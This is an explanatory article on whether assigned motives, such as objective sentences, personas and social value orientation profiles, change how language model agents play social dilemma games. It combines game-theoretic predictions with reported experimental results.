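# Do stated motives change how language model agents play social games?

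## Social dilemmas and the ways a model can be given a motive

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. In overfishing, the standard example, each fisher gains from a bigger catch, but the stock collapses if everyone takes one. A player's payoff is what the rules give them at the end of the game, whether points, money or penalties. Players cooperate when they take the action that helps the others but lowers their own payoff, and defect when they take the action that gives them a higher payoff.

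Economists and psychologists have long used these games to study how people weigh their own interest against other people's. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play them. The practical reason, according to Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, is that developers increasingly deploy models to negotiate, coordinate and decide for their users, and these agents will face conflicts between what benefits their user and what benefits everyone. In many of the experiments, researchers also give the model a goal, which may be its own score, the good of the group or a win over the other player, and measure whether stating it changes the model's moves.

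### How a model plays

A language model takes in text and returns text. To turn it into a player, a researcher wraps it in ordinary computer code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness first sends a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, followed by the rules with their payoffs, the history of earlier moves and a request for a decision in a fixed format. It then extracts the move from the model's reply, calculates the payoffs from both players' moves and adds the result to the next prompt. The model carries nothing over from round to round except what this text contains.

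Studies differ in how they turn a model's reply into a move. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models answer in JSON, a text format that a program can read directly, with one field for reasoning and one for a whole number of points. Han and colleagues let the model answer freely and searched the answer for the chosen option. If the search failed, they asked up to two more times and then recorded a defection, so an unclear reply could lower a model's cooperation rate (the share of its moves that are cooperative) but never raise it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked for a percentage on each action and drew the move at random using those percentages. They also called the actions "A0" and "A1", because a model that sees the words "cooperate" and "defect" may recite a textbook answer. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural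 alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) used the probability that the model gave to each of two letters as the first thing it would write, instead of a written decision. A cooperation rate of 60% can therefore mean that a model cooperated in six rounds out of ten, or that it gave cooperation a 60% probability in every round.

### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues use, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

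The public goods game extends the same conflict to groups. Each player receives some points and privately decides how many to put into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, regardless of what they contributed. The multiplier is between 1 and the number of players, so each contributed point increases the group's total but leaves the contributor with less than if they had kept it.

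In one round from Long and Teplica's experiment, two players have 10 points each and the multiplier is 1.6. Player A contributes 8 points and player B contributes 2. The pool of 10 grows to 16, and each player receives 8. A kept 2 points, so A ends with 10. B kept 8, so B ends with 16. Each point A contributes returns 0.8 points to each player, so A loses 1.6 points by contributing 8, and B gains 6.4. A ends with what each player would have had if neither had contributed, and B ends with what each would have had if both had contributed everything. B is free-riding, which means taking a share of what others contribute while contributing little or nothing.

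In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models a two-sentence prompt that asks them to split $100 and answer with a single number. The game is not strictly a social dilemma, since the total is fixed and the recipient has no move. That also makes it useful, because neither fear of retaliation nor hope of a returned favour can explain a gift.

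The trust game restores both. In the version Long and Teplica describe, the first player receives $10 and sends any part of it to the second. The amount sent triples before it reaches the second player, who decides how much to send back. Tewolde and colleagues use a variant in which the players move simultaneously. Each player gets 10 points if one trusts and the other shares, and 4 points if one mistrusts and the other keeps.

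In the centipede game, two players take turns with a growing pot. On each turn, a player can take most of the pot and end the game, or pass. Saponara and colleagues start the pot at 40 points and add 40 each turn, so it reaches 240 on the sixth and last turn. The player who takes gets three quarters of the pot, and the other gets the rest. If the player passes on the last turn, both get nothing in one version and 140 points each in the other. A player who reasons backwards from the last turn, and expects the other to do the same, takes on the first turn and gets 30 points, leaving the other with 10.

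Shared-resource games add a stock that regrows. Most studies with models use the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes its agents as playing fishermen who alternate between choosing a catch and discussing it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules for a version without discussion: the pool holds at most 100 units, whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5 units. Starting from a full pool, five agents can each take 10 units per round for all 12 rounds, but if each takes 20, the game ends after the first round.

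### Three ways to put a motive into a prompt

The most direct way to give a model a motive is to state what it should maximise or minimise. Long and Teplica opened some of their prompts with "Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff" and others with "Prioritize collective welfare", and also used a neutral version that gave only the rules. Few experiments include a baseline with no stated goal. The standard prompt in *CoopEval* includes "Your objective is to maximize your total points", Han and colleagues tell the player to minimise its total penalty, and the agents in *Theory of Scene* are told to maximise their harvest over the long run. A model that defects under one of these prompts is following its instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how it would play with no goal stated.

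In experiments with people, participants usually care about the payoffs because they are paid in money. A model has no use for points, and the payoff table alone does not specify that more is better. Tewolde and colleagues note that their games are dilemmas only on the assumption that the payoffs capture everything the agent cares about. Researchers add the objective sentence to try to make that assumption true.

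A persona prompt describes the player instead of the goal. It can be as short as Han and colleagues' "You are selfish", or differ by a single adjective. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* changes only one word, from "a generous decision maker" to "a selfish decision maker", so any difference in the split must come from that word. In older work, *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 twelve small character sketches, among them a ruthless equities trader, a cunning strategist and a selfless philanthropist. Three control prompts, one of them blank, gave no such character. Each type of character had three wordings, so that no finding would depend on one phrase. The precaution was sensible, since *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), a study of models in the dictator game, reports that slight changes of wording significantly affect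 the decision. That study therefore tests several system prompts, each with several neutral rewordings of the task.

A prompt often contains both a persona and an objective, and the two can conflict. In their dictator game, Phelps and Russell told every character, including the selfless philanthropist, that the goal was to earn money for itself, and a few lines later told it to stay consistent with its role. A gift from the philanthropist therefore shows which of the two instructions prevailed. This is a harder test of the persona than most, but it makes the size of the persona's effect less clear. Some instructions don't fit neatly into either type, such as "You only care about your own payoff", which Phelps and Russell quote from earlier work by the economist John Horton and which describes a character entirely in terms of a goal.

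The third way is to give the model a record of past choices and require it to act consistently with them. Saponara and colleagues listed six earlier decisions about dividing points with another participant, marked what "you chose" in each, and told the model that these choices reflect its preferences and that it "must act accordingly" from then on. People in an earlier experiment, not the model, had made these choices. A record alone would leave the model to infer the motive, but this prompt ended with a numerical score for the six choices and the name of the category that score belongs to. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of the record from that of the label, which works much like a persona prompt.

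### The scale behind the record

The score is an angle on a scale of social value orientation (SVO), a measure of how much weight a player puts on others' payoffs relative to its own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, built the test for people. It has six items, each a range of possible divisions between oneself and a stranger, running for instance from 100 points for me and 50 for you to 50 for me and 100 for you. The person marks one division on each. With the average amount kept written as *S* and the average amount given as *O*, the score is

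SVO = arctan[(*O* − 50) / (*S* − 50)].

Someone who always picks the most equal division on offer keeps an average of 82.2 points over the six items and gives 74.7, so the fraction is 24.7 / 32.2 and the angle is about 37.5 degrees. A larger angle means more concern for the other person. A negative angle means that the player reduces the other person's points, and may sacrifice some of its own, to stay ahead.

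| Category | Range of angles | Angle of a perfectly consistent chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | below −12.04° | −16.26° (widens the lead over the other) |
| Individualist | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° (maximises own points) |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.09° to 52.91° (maximises the joint total), or 37.48° (minimises inequality) |
| Altruist | above 57.15° | 61.39° (maximises the other's points) |

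The boundaries look arbitrary because Murphy and colleagues placed each one halfway between the angles of neighbouring ideal types, and the six items cover only part of the possible divisions. The scale is stable among people, with 41 of 46 subjects falling into the same category a week later. It predicts single decisions less well. In a second sample of 100 people, the angle had a real but weak correlation of 0.24 with the choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Theorists can also convert the angle into a weight on the other player's payoff and use it to predict a move.

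### Assigned, reported and written motives

Researchers can use the SVO test on a model in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can give the model somebody's score and watch it play, or they can give it the six items and compute a score from its answers. The first way uses an assigned motive, which is a goal, character or preference supplied by the prompt. The second uses a reported motive, which is the model's answer when asked what it wants or values. A motive may also appear in written reasoning, the text a model produces about a decision before giving its move.

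Experimenters control an assigned motive, so comparing a model's choices with and without it shows how the words affect those choices, but not that the model has the preference. Saponara and colleagues conclude that their method requires only that a model can match choices to a described preference, and half of their prompts simply tell the model to predict what a person with the given record would do. An instruction can also be ambiguous. Han and colleagues present the prisoner's dilemma as a criminal interrogation, where "You are cooperative" could mean loyal to one's accomplice or helpful to the police.

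A model can describe its motives coherently without tending to act on them. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions give stable, humanlike answers about their traits, but that these answers only weakly predict what the models do in behavioural tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found much the same across 25 models, even though it derived its test situations from the same statements the models had agreed or disagreed with. The mismatch may be partly due to the questionnaires. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) notes that broad personality questionnaires have limited power to predict behaviour, and examines when narrower questions, asked in the same session as the task, predict it better.

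The reasoning a model writes alongside its move may not explain why it made that move, because the reasoning is also output from the same prompt. Long and Teplica, citing earlier tests of such explanations, decline to treat them as a reliable account of behaviour. Phelps and Russell print a transcript that illustrates the difficulty. The prompt tells GPT-3.5 that it is a helpful and cooperative individual who values teamwork. In the first round, the model explains that it believes cooperation and teamwork are important, and cooperates. The explanation repeats the persona almost word for word, and readers cannot tell from the transcript whether it guided the choice or merely accompanied it.

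## What a stated motive predicts in theory

To judge how faithfully a model follows a stated motive, a researcher needs to know what an agent that fully adopted the motive would do. That depends on the game as well as the motive, so a purely selfish player should sometimes cooperate and a player with real concern for others should sometimes defect.

### Weighing the other player's payoff

Game theorists describe a motive with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. A simple version for two players is

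utility = own payoff + *w* × other's payoff.

The weight *w* is 0 for an agent that cares only about its own payoff and 1 for an agent that cares about the total. Taken literally, Long and Teplica's instruction to prioritise collective welfare corresponds to a weight of 1. According to *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), a study of agents that learn by trial and error, most accounts of social value orientation reduce to a weighted sum like this one.

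*The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) weights a player's own outcome by the cosine of the SVO angle and the other player's by the sine. Dividing both weights by the cosine leaves a weight of 1 on the player's own outcome and *w* = tan(angle) on the other's.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, if the other player cooperates, cooperating gives both players 2, for a utility of 2 + 2*w*. Defecting gives the agent 3 and the other player nothing, for a utility of 3. Cooperating is therefore better when *w* > 0.5. If the other player defects, cooperating has a utility of 3*w* and defecting 1 + *w*, so the threshold is the same. The agent should therefore cooperate whenever its weight on the other player's payoff exceeds 0.5, an angle of about 26.6 degrees, whatever it expects the other player to do.

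The threshold is lower in the two-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. For each point contributed, the contributor loses a net 0.2 points and the other player gains 0.8. Contributing is better if 0.8*w* > 0.2, so the threshold for *w* is 0.25, or about 14 degrees.

An agent at 24 degrees has a weight of about 0.45. Murphy and colleagues would label it prosocial, since that category starts at 22.45 degrees. It should contribute everything in the public goods game and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter who saw only the defection might wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored its motive.

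The conversion is only approximate for scores from the six-item test. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) points out that the test's angle differs from the one in an older measure, which uses 24 choices on a circle of possible divisions. An agent that maximised the weighted sum with *w* = 0.45 would pick one end of the range on every item and score about 37 degrees, not the 24 degrees the conversion gives. That agent still counts as prosocial and defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so the example holds. But a score in a prompt does not determine a weight precisely, so predictions close to a threshold deserve little confidence.

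The prisoner's dilemma above has a single threshold because defecting gains one point whatever the other player does, but other versions have two. Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. A lone defector gets *T*, short for temptation, while the cooperator it exploits gets *S*, short for sucker. Two cooperators get *R* each, for reward, and two defectors get *P* each, for punishment. Cooperating with a cooperator requires *w* > (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), and cooperating with a defector requires *w* > (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *P*).

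| Game | Weight needed if the other cooperates | Weight needed if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.50 (26.6°) | 0.50 (26.6°) |
| Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs 7, 5, 3, 0 | 0.40 (21.8°) | 0.75 (36.9°) |
| Prisoner's dilemma, penalties 0, 2, 6, 10 | 0.25 (14.0°) | 0.67 (33.7°) |
| Public goods, two players, multiplier 1.6 | 0.25 (14.0°) | 0.25 (14.0°) |

Phelps and Russell use the payoffs in the second row, and Han and colleagues use the penalties in the third. In both games, an agent whose weight lies between the two thresholds should cooperate only if it expects the other player to. With payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 and a weight of 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 7.5 to each player and defecting against a cooperator is worth 7, so neither player has a reason to defect. Mutual defection is worth 4.5 and cooperating with a defector is worth 3.5, so if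 both are defecting, neither has a reason to switch. The weight turns the dilemma into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) calls a stag hunt, after a fable in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. A player with a fully prosocial motive may therefore defect because it expects its partner to defect.

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) uses a related calculation to compare the games themselves. It adds a fraction of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff and finds the smallest fraction at which some outcome that is best for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium. That fraction is 1 for the prisoner's dilemma in the first row and one third for the public goods game. A model given the same persona in both games can therefore cooperate at different rates without being inconsistent.

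The weighted sum has no term for fairness. In the dictator game, the other player gains whatever the agent gives away, so the agent should keep all $100 if its weight is below 1 and give it all away if its weight is above 1. Phelps and Russell note that people often split the money equally. Predicting an equal split requires another term in the formula, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes. The thresholds also depend on the formula being linear. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) transforms the payoffs differently, and its threshold for the prisoner's dilemma is a ratio of logarithms.

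### When self-interest recommends cooperation

Repeating a game changes what a selfish agent should do, because the other player can respond to its earlier moves. Phelps and Russell's experiment with GPT-3.5 had six announced rounds with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0. One of its programmed partners played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

An agent that always defects against this partner earns 7 points in the first round and 3 in each of the other five, for a total of 22. An agent that always cooperates earns 30. Cooperating five times and defecting in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate, earns 25 + 7 = 32, more than any other plan. A selfish agent that knows how its partner plays should therefore cooperate in five of the six rounds, or 83%. If it defects throughout, it earns 10 points less than it could, so a low cooperation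 rate does not measure how well an agent follows a selfish motive.

The right rate of cooperation also depends on the partner. Against one that always cooperates or always defects, a selfish agent should never cooperate. Against a tit-for-tat partner that opens with defection, it should cooperate for five rounds, though it scores nothing in the first, and defect in the sixth. That earns 27 points, compared with 18 for defecting throughout. Phelps and Russell used all four partners. Over one game with each, a selfish agent that knew which partner it had would cooperate in 10 of 24 rounds, or 42%. The models were not told which partner they had, so a selfish model would have had to guess or use some rounds to find out.

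Two selfish agents can sustain cooperation between themselves if neither knows which round will be the last. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout is worth *R*/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting now brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

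δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The minimum continuation probability is 0.5 for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and also for 7, 5, 3 and 0. Tewolde and colleagues set the probability at 0.8 in their repeated games. At that probability, cooperating throughout with such a partner in their prisoner's dilemma earns 10 points on average, and defecting from the start earns 7.

The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that constant defection by everyone remains an equilibrium in the repeated game. A selfish motive is therefore compatible with a cooperation rate of 0% or of 100%, depending on what each player expects of the other.

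A known last round seems to rule out cooperation between two selfish players. Both defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterward. Cooperating in the second-to-last round cannot change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. This does not contradict the tit-for-tat calculation, because a tit-for-tat program copies the other player's last move and does not reason about the end of the game.

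Backward induction, though, requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1982 result by the economist David Kreps and colleagues that if a player thinks there is some chance the other is playing tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both defect only near the end. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play 100 rounds, and they did not simply defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report on the experiment, doubted that people could reason backwards through so many moves. A model that is instructed to be selfish but cooperates in a game with an announced end may therefore still be following that instruction.

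Combining the weights with backward induction predicts when a centipede game will end. In the version from Saponara and colleagues that ends in an equal split, suppose that both players have the same weight and know it. If the weight is below 0.2, the first player takes the larger share at once. Between 0.2 and 0.43 the game ends on the second turn, and between 0.43 and 0.5 on the third. Above 0.5 both players pass every time. A small change in the weight near 0.5 should therefore determine whether the players stop halfway or play to the end.

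### Earning more and beating the other player

Selfish and competitive instructions predict different choices, though experimenters often treat them as two versions of the same thing. A selfish agent gives the other player's payoff a weight of 0, while a competitive agent gives it a weight of −1 because it maximises its own payoff minus the other player's. One item in Murphy and colleagues' test offers splits ranging from 85 points for oneself and 15 for the other person to 100 and 50. The selfish agent chooses 100 and 50, while the competitive agent chooses 85 and 15, giving up 15 points to increase its lead from 50 to 70.

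Selfish and competitive agents both defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but they can behave differently in a stag hunt. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two players who hunt the stag together get 4 each, a player who hunts hare gets 3, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt the stag should join in. A competitive agent should hunt hare, because it prefers a 3–0 lead to a 4–4 tie.

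Competitive and selfish agents may play the six-round game the same way against tit-for-tat. An agent that always defects wins by 22 to 15, and one that defects only in the last round wins by 32 to 25. Both plans win by 7 points, so a purely competitive agent has no reason to prefer either, while a selfish agent scores 10 points more by waiting. If the game might stop after any round, the competitive agent should defect at once, because the game could end before it takes the lead.

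Competitive and selfish motives are easy to confuse, as Phelps and Russell's predictions show. They first conjecture that competitive characters will defect unconditionally, and that selfish ones will sometimes cooperate to win a partner's trust before exploiting it. In their formal hypotheses, they reverse this order and predict that selfish characters will cooperate least. Their personas also mix the motives. The equities trader in the competitive group "prioritizes personal gain" and enjoys outsmarting others. This description doesn't settle whether the trader would give up some of its own payoff to see a rival do worse.

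### Changing the size of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should change none of these predictions. If the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 30, 20, 10 and 0, the gain from defecting and the loss to the other player both become ten times larger. The thresholds for *w* and δ are ratios of payoff differences, so the multiplier cancels out. Han and colleagues explain that, in standard utility theory, the new numbers describe the same game in different units, with the same best replies and equilibria.

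The prediction holds only for an agent that cares about nothing except the payoffs and does not react to how the numbers look. Suppose a player values keeping faith with its partner at a fixed 1.5 points. In the original game it cooperates, because defecting would gain it only 1 point. When the payoffs are ten times larger, defecting gains 10 points, so it defects. Han and colleagues point out that their interrogation story and persona line could add considerations of this kind, which do not grow with the penalties. The five models they tested did change their play with the scale. This is evidence that the models were not simply minimising their penalties, but it does not show what else influenced their moves.

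### What a comparison of prompts can identify

Comparing a model's play under "You are cooperative" and "You are selfish" measures the effect of the instruction in a particular game against particular partners, not a preference the model holds without it. A neutral prompt does not reveal such a preference either, because play under it is also a response to a prompt. Phelps and Russell argue that a language model has no intrinsic character beneath the ones that prompts create, and that hidden text usually sets up even the familiar helpful assistant. Identical play under neutral and selfish prompts does not prove that the model is selfish by default. It may have ignored the instruction, or many different motives may lead to the same move in that game.

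Researchers can learn more by keeping the instruction fixed and changing the game. An agent that contributes in the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6 but defects in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 behaves as if its weight were between 0.25 and 0.5. No weight fits an agent that contributes nothing in that public goods game but cooperates in a single round of that prisoner's dilemma. A persona that produced this pattern would have changed the model's moves without giving the model a consistent goal of this kind. A consistent weight across many games would be much better evidence that the model had applied the stated motive, though the weight could still reflect a preference that lasts only while the prompt is in place.

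## Two-player experiments with assigned characters and preferences

### One sentence about what to care about

In 2023, the economist John Horton had versions of GPT-3 divide money after reading one of three sentences: "You only care about your own payoff", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" or "You only care about fairness between players". Phelps and Russell report that the sentences had the expected effects in the newer versions of GPT-3 and made no difference in the older ones. The first two sentences correspond to weights of 0 and 1 on the other player's payoff, but the weighted sum cannot represent the third.

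Horton used dictator games with only two possible divisions, taken from a 2002 experiment with people by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In one game, the left option gives the chooser 600 and the other player 300, and the right option gives the chooser 500 and the other player 700. A selfish chooser goes left. The right option has both the larger total and the smaller gap, so a chooser following either of the other two sentences goes right.

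Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, reran six of these games on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek. Each model played every game 100 times with each sentence and, with few exceptions, chose the option that matched the sentence. DeepSeek and Llama did not do so in a game where the more equal option had the lower total payoff. They rejected that option even when told to care only about fairness, and none of the human subjects had chosen it either.

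Without any of the sentences, Llama leaned towards its own payoff and the other three models towards the larger total. None of them matched the human choices, even though their training data almost certainly included the original study. Because the models' default choices differ, the same sentence shifts some models further than others.

None of the three types alone matched how people played. Horton and colleagues looked for the mixture of agents that came closest to the human choices. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% selfish agents, 37% agents that maximised the total and 10% agents that cared about fairness. The best mixtures for the other three models contained no fairness agents. They then tested the mixtures on new games, in which the first player either settles the division or leaves it to the second. The mixtures had a mean squared error of 0.094 against human choices, about half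 the 0.182 for agents with no stated preference.

The sentences are easy to follow, though, because each one states a decision rule, the prompt lists the payoffs, and the model only has to add or compare a few numbers. The first set of games does not test whether a model can apply a motive when the best move depends on what another player will do.

An early experiment by Guo, which Phelps and Russell summarise, had GPT-3.5 agents play each other. Every agent received an instruction to pretend to be human and a list of priorities that included profit maximisation and strategic thinking. Half of the prompts added "social preferences" to the list without defining them. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing, agents with the added words accepted more offers. In the prisoner's dilemma, they were much more likely than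 the other agents to cooperate after defecting against a cooperator in the first round, as if they disliked being ahead.

### Five kinds of character in GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell replaced such short statements with characters and tested them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They wrote fifteen opening lines, of which twelve described characters and three were controls, and combined each with 30 random variations in the names and order of the options, the use of capital letters, the partner's pronoun and whether the model had to explain itself. Each of the 450 combinations counted as one participant. Each participant played the four programmed partners three times each, on each of three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 32,400 games.

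| Type of character | Prisoner's dilemma, mean cooperation rate | Prisoner's dilemma, median | Dictator game, mean share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The order is the same in both games and is roughly what the words suggest. However, individual choices varied considerably around the averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard deviation within every group was at least 0.37, which is more than the gap between the altruistic and competitive averages. In the dictator game, participants mostly gave either nothing or half the money, so the control average of 0.18 reflects a majority who gave nothing and a minority who split equally.

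GPT-3.5 also refused to play or gave an invalid answer in about a tenth of the prisoner's dilemma games, and the researchers excluded those games. This removed about 4% of the cooperative group's games and 15% of the control group's. The exclusions cannot explain the gap between altruistic and competitive characters. Even if the missing altruistic games had contained no cooperation and the missing competitive games had contained only cooperation, the average cooperation rates would be about 0.62 for altruistic characters and 0.43 for competitive ones. The small difference between the cooperative and control groups is less certain.

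### Which predictions failed

Phelps and Russell made ten predictions. The data clearly supported three, partly supported four and contradicted three. They had predicted that selfish characters would cooperate least, whoever the partner was, but competitive characters cooperated less than selfish ones in all three versions of GPT-3.5.

The selfish characters' average of 41% almost equals the 42% calculated earlier for a selfish agent that knows its partner, but the match is a coincidence. That agent never cooperates with a partner that cooperates unconditionally. In the two older versions of GPT-3.5, selfish characters reciprocated cooperation instead of exploiting it. Their odds of cooperating with this partner were about 2.5 times as high as with one that always defected in the March version, and 1.8 times as high in the June version. In the November version, the partner made no clear difference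 to how often selfish characters cooperated.

The researchers also wrongly predicted that cooperative characters would treat a partner that defects first and then plays tit-for-tat differently from one that always defects. A player can win over the first partner by cooperating once, but the second never cooperates. No group of characters treated the two partners differently in any of the three versions. Changing the character changed how often GPT-3.5 cooperated, but no character was noticeably better at finding out whether a hostile partner would return cooperation.

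The third failed prediction was that the three versions would play alike. They differed most clearly when playing altruistic characters, who were supposed to cooperate whatever their partner did. In the November version these characters came close, cooperating at least 75% of the time with every partner. In the older versions they cooperated less with partners that opened by defecting. Phelps and Russell attribute the difference to the later model's additional training on human feedback, although a comparison of three releases cannot isolate that cause.

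One partly supported prediction was that every group would differ from the controls. In the prisoner's dilemma, the control group played much like the cooperative group, and Phelps and Russell suggest that GPT may return cooperation by default. In the dictator game, however, the controls gave less than half as much as the cooperative characters.

One of the three successes, the researchers' prediction of more cooperation in repeated games than in single ones, deserves less weight than it seems to. The repeated-game figure, 0.56, is the share of cooperative moves in the prisoner's dilemma, while the single-game figure, 0.18, is the share of money given away in the dictator game. The comparison therefore changes the game, the scale and what a player gives up to be kind, as well as the number of rounds.

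The prompts for the two games state the objective differently. The dictator prompt told every participant to earn money "for yourself", while the prisoner's dilemma template that Phelps and Russell published says only that "the object is to earn as much money as possible". The controls received these instructions too, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-3.5 plays without a financial goal. The researchers accepted that the instructions conflicted with the kinder characters because they wanted only the character to vary, and because they regard earning money for oneself as the essential instruction of all economic games. Since only the dictator prompt specified whose money counted, its wording may also have contributed to the low gifts in that game.

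### Generosity without an assigned motive

*Benevolent Dictators?* tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini, as dictators with no such instruction. Each model received $10 and a neutral request to divide it with another participant. The models usually split the money equally, whereas people in similar experiments give away about 28% on average, and most of the GPT-3.5 controls gave nothing. Because the models are different, this comparison cannot measure the effect of the money sentence, but the difference is consistent with that sentence discouraging gifts.

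The same study varied the system prompt, using an empty one, three short lines such as "You are a helpful assistant", and the four longer prompts that companies had written for DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The short lines made little difference to most models. DeepSeek's prompt made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, and so did Grok's. Claude's prompt had no marked effect on any of them.

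These instructions were written for a commercial assistant, and the researchers did not choose them to make agents generous, but they had that effect. This is a problem for experiments that compare a character with a blank or very short control, as Phelps and Russell did, because some of the difference could come from adding any substantial text. A control of similar length that has nothing to do with money would help to separate the effect of the character from the effect of added text. Changing a single adjective would also help, as other researchers have done with "generous" and "selfish" in prompts for Llama.

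### Preferences copied from people

Saponara and colleagues took preferences from a human sample instead of inventing characters. In an earlier experiment, 164 people had played the version of the centipede game that ends with nothing for either player, and 162 had played the version that ends in an equal split. Their answers to the SVO test formed 56 different profiles. The researchers put each profile into the prompts of eight models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5.

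Each model had its reasoning mode switched off and faced each of the six turns separately, as though the game had reached that point. The researchers recorded its probability of taking the larger share and ending the game. They then averaged the 56 results for each turn, giving more weight to the more common profiles so that the simulated population had the same mix of preferences as the human one. They compared the two populations using the mean absolute error, the average gap between the simulated and human probabilities of taking.

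Without a profile, the models played very differently from one another. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma and the smaller Qwen took at almost every turn. GPT-5.1 passed every time in the version with the equal split. Its successor GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took from the third turn onward. Most of the models played the two versions almost identically, whereas people responded to the different endings.

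| Ending of the game | Average error without a profile | Average error with profiles | Average reduction per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either player | 0.32 | 0.24 | 25% |
| Equal split | 0.46 | 0.28 | 36% |

The profiles brought the models closer to people, but an error of 0.24 still means the probability of taking is off by 24 percentage points on average. Saponara and colleagues also compared the models with a random player that has a 50% chance of taking on every turn. In the game that ends with nothing, the random player was closer to the human results than every model except GPT-5.4 Mini and the larger Qwen. In the game with the equal split, it was closer than three of the eight models.

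A coin toss is hard to beat on this measure because its error can never exceed 50 points, while a model that always takes can be wrong by nearly 100. Averaging over 56 profiles also tends to pull a model's probabilities away from the extremes, so the error could fall even if the model's responses to the profiles made no sense.

The researchers checked for this by relating the SVO score in the prompt to the model's choice. For each turn, they fitted a logistic curve,

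probability of taking = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × SVO)),

where *b*₀ sets the probability at an angle of zero and a negative *b*₁ means that more prosocial profiles take less often. The value of *b*₁ was negative in eleven of the twelve cases. On the third turn of the game with the equal split, for example, *b*₀ is 1.243 and *b*₁ is −0.0506. The probability of taking is then 78% for an angle of zero and 34% for 37.5 degrees, the score of someone who always picks the most equal division.

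The exception is the last turn of the other game, where passing leaves both players with nothing, so even a prosocial player has reason to take. There the curve for taking rises slightly, from 90% to 93% between the same two angles. The profiles therefore did not simply make the models pass more.

The last turn of the game with the equal split allows a stricter test, because the player doesn't have to guess what the other will do next. Passing is better when the player's weight on the other's payoff exceeds 0.5. An agent at zero degrees should therefore always take, but the fitted probability of taking is 59%. An agent at 37.5 degrees should always pass, but the fitted probability of taking is still 33%. The models moved in the right direction but much less than a consistent agent would. These curves pool all eight models, some of which stayed close to their default behavior, and half of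 the prompts asked for a prediction about a person, who might not be consistent either.

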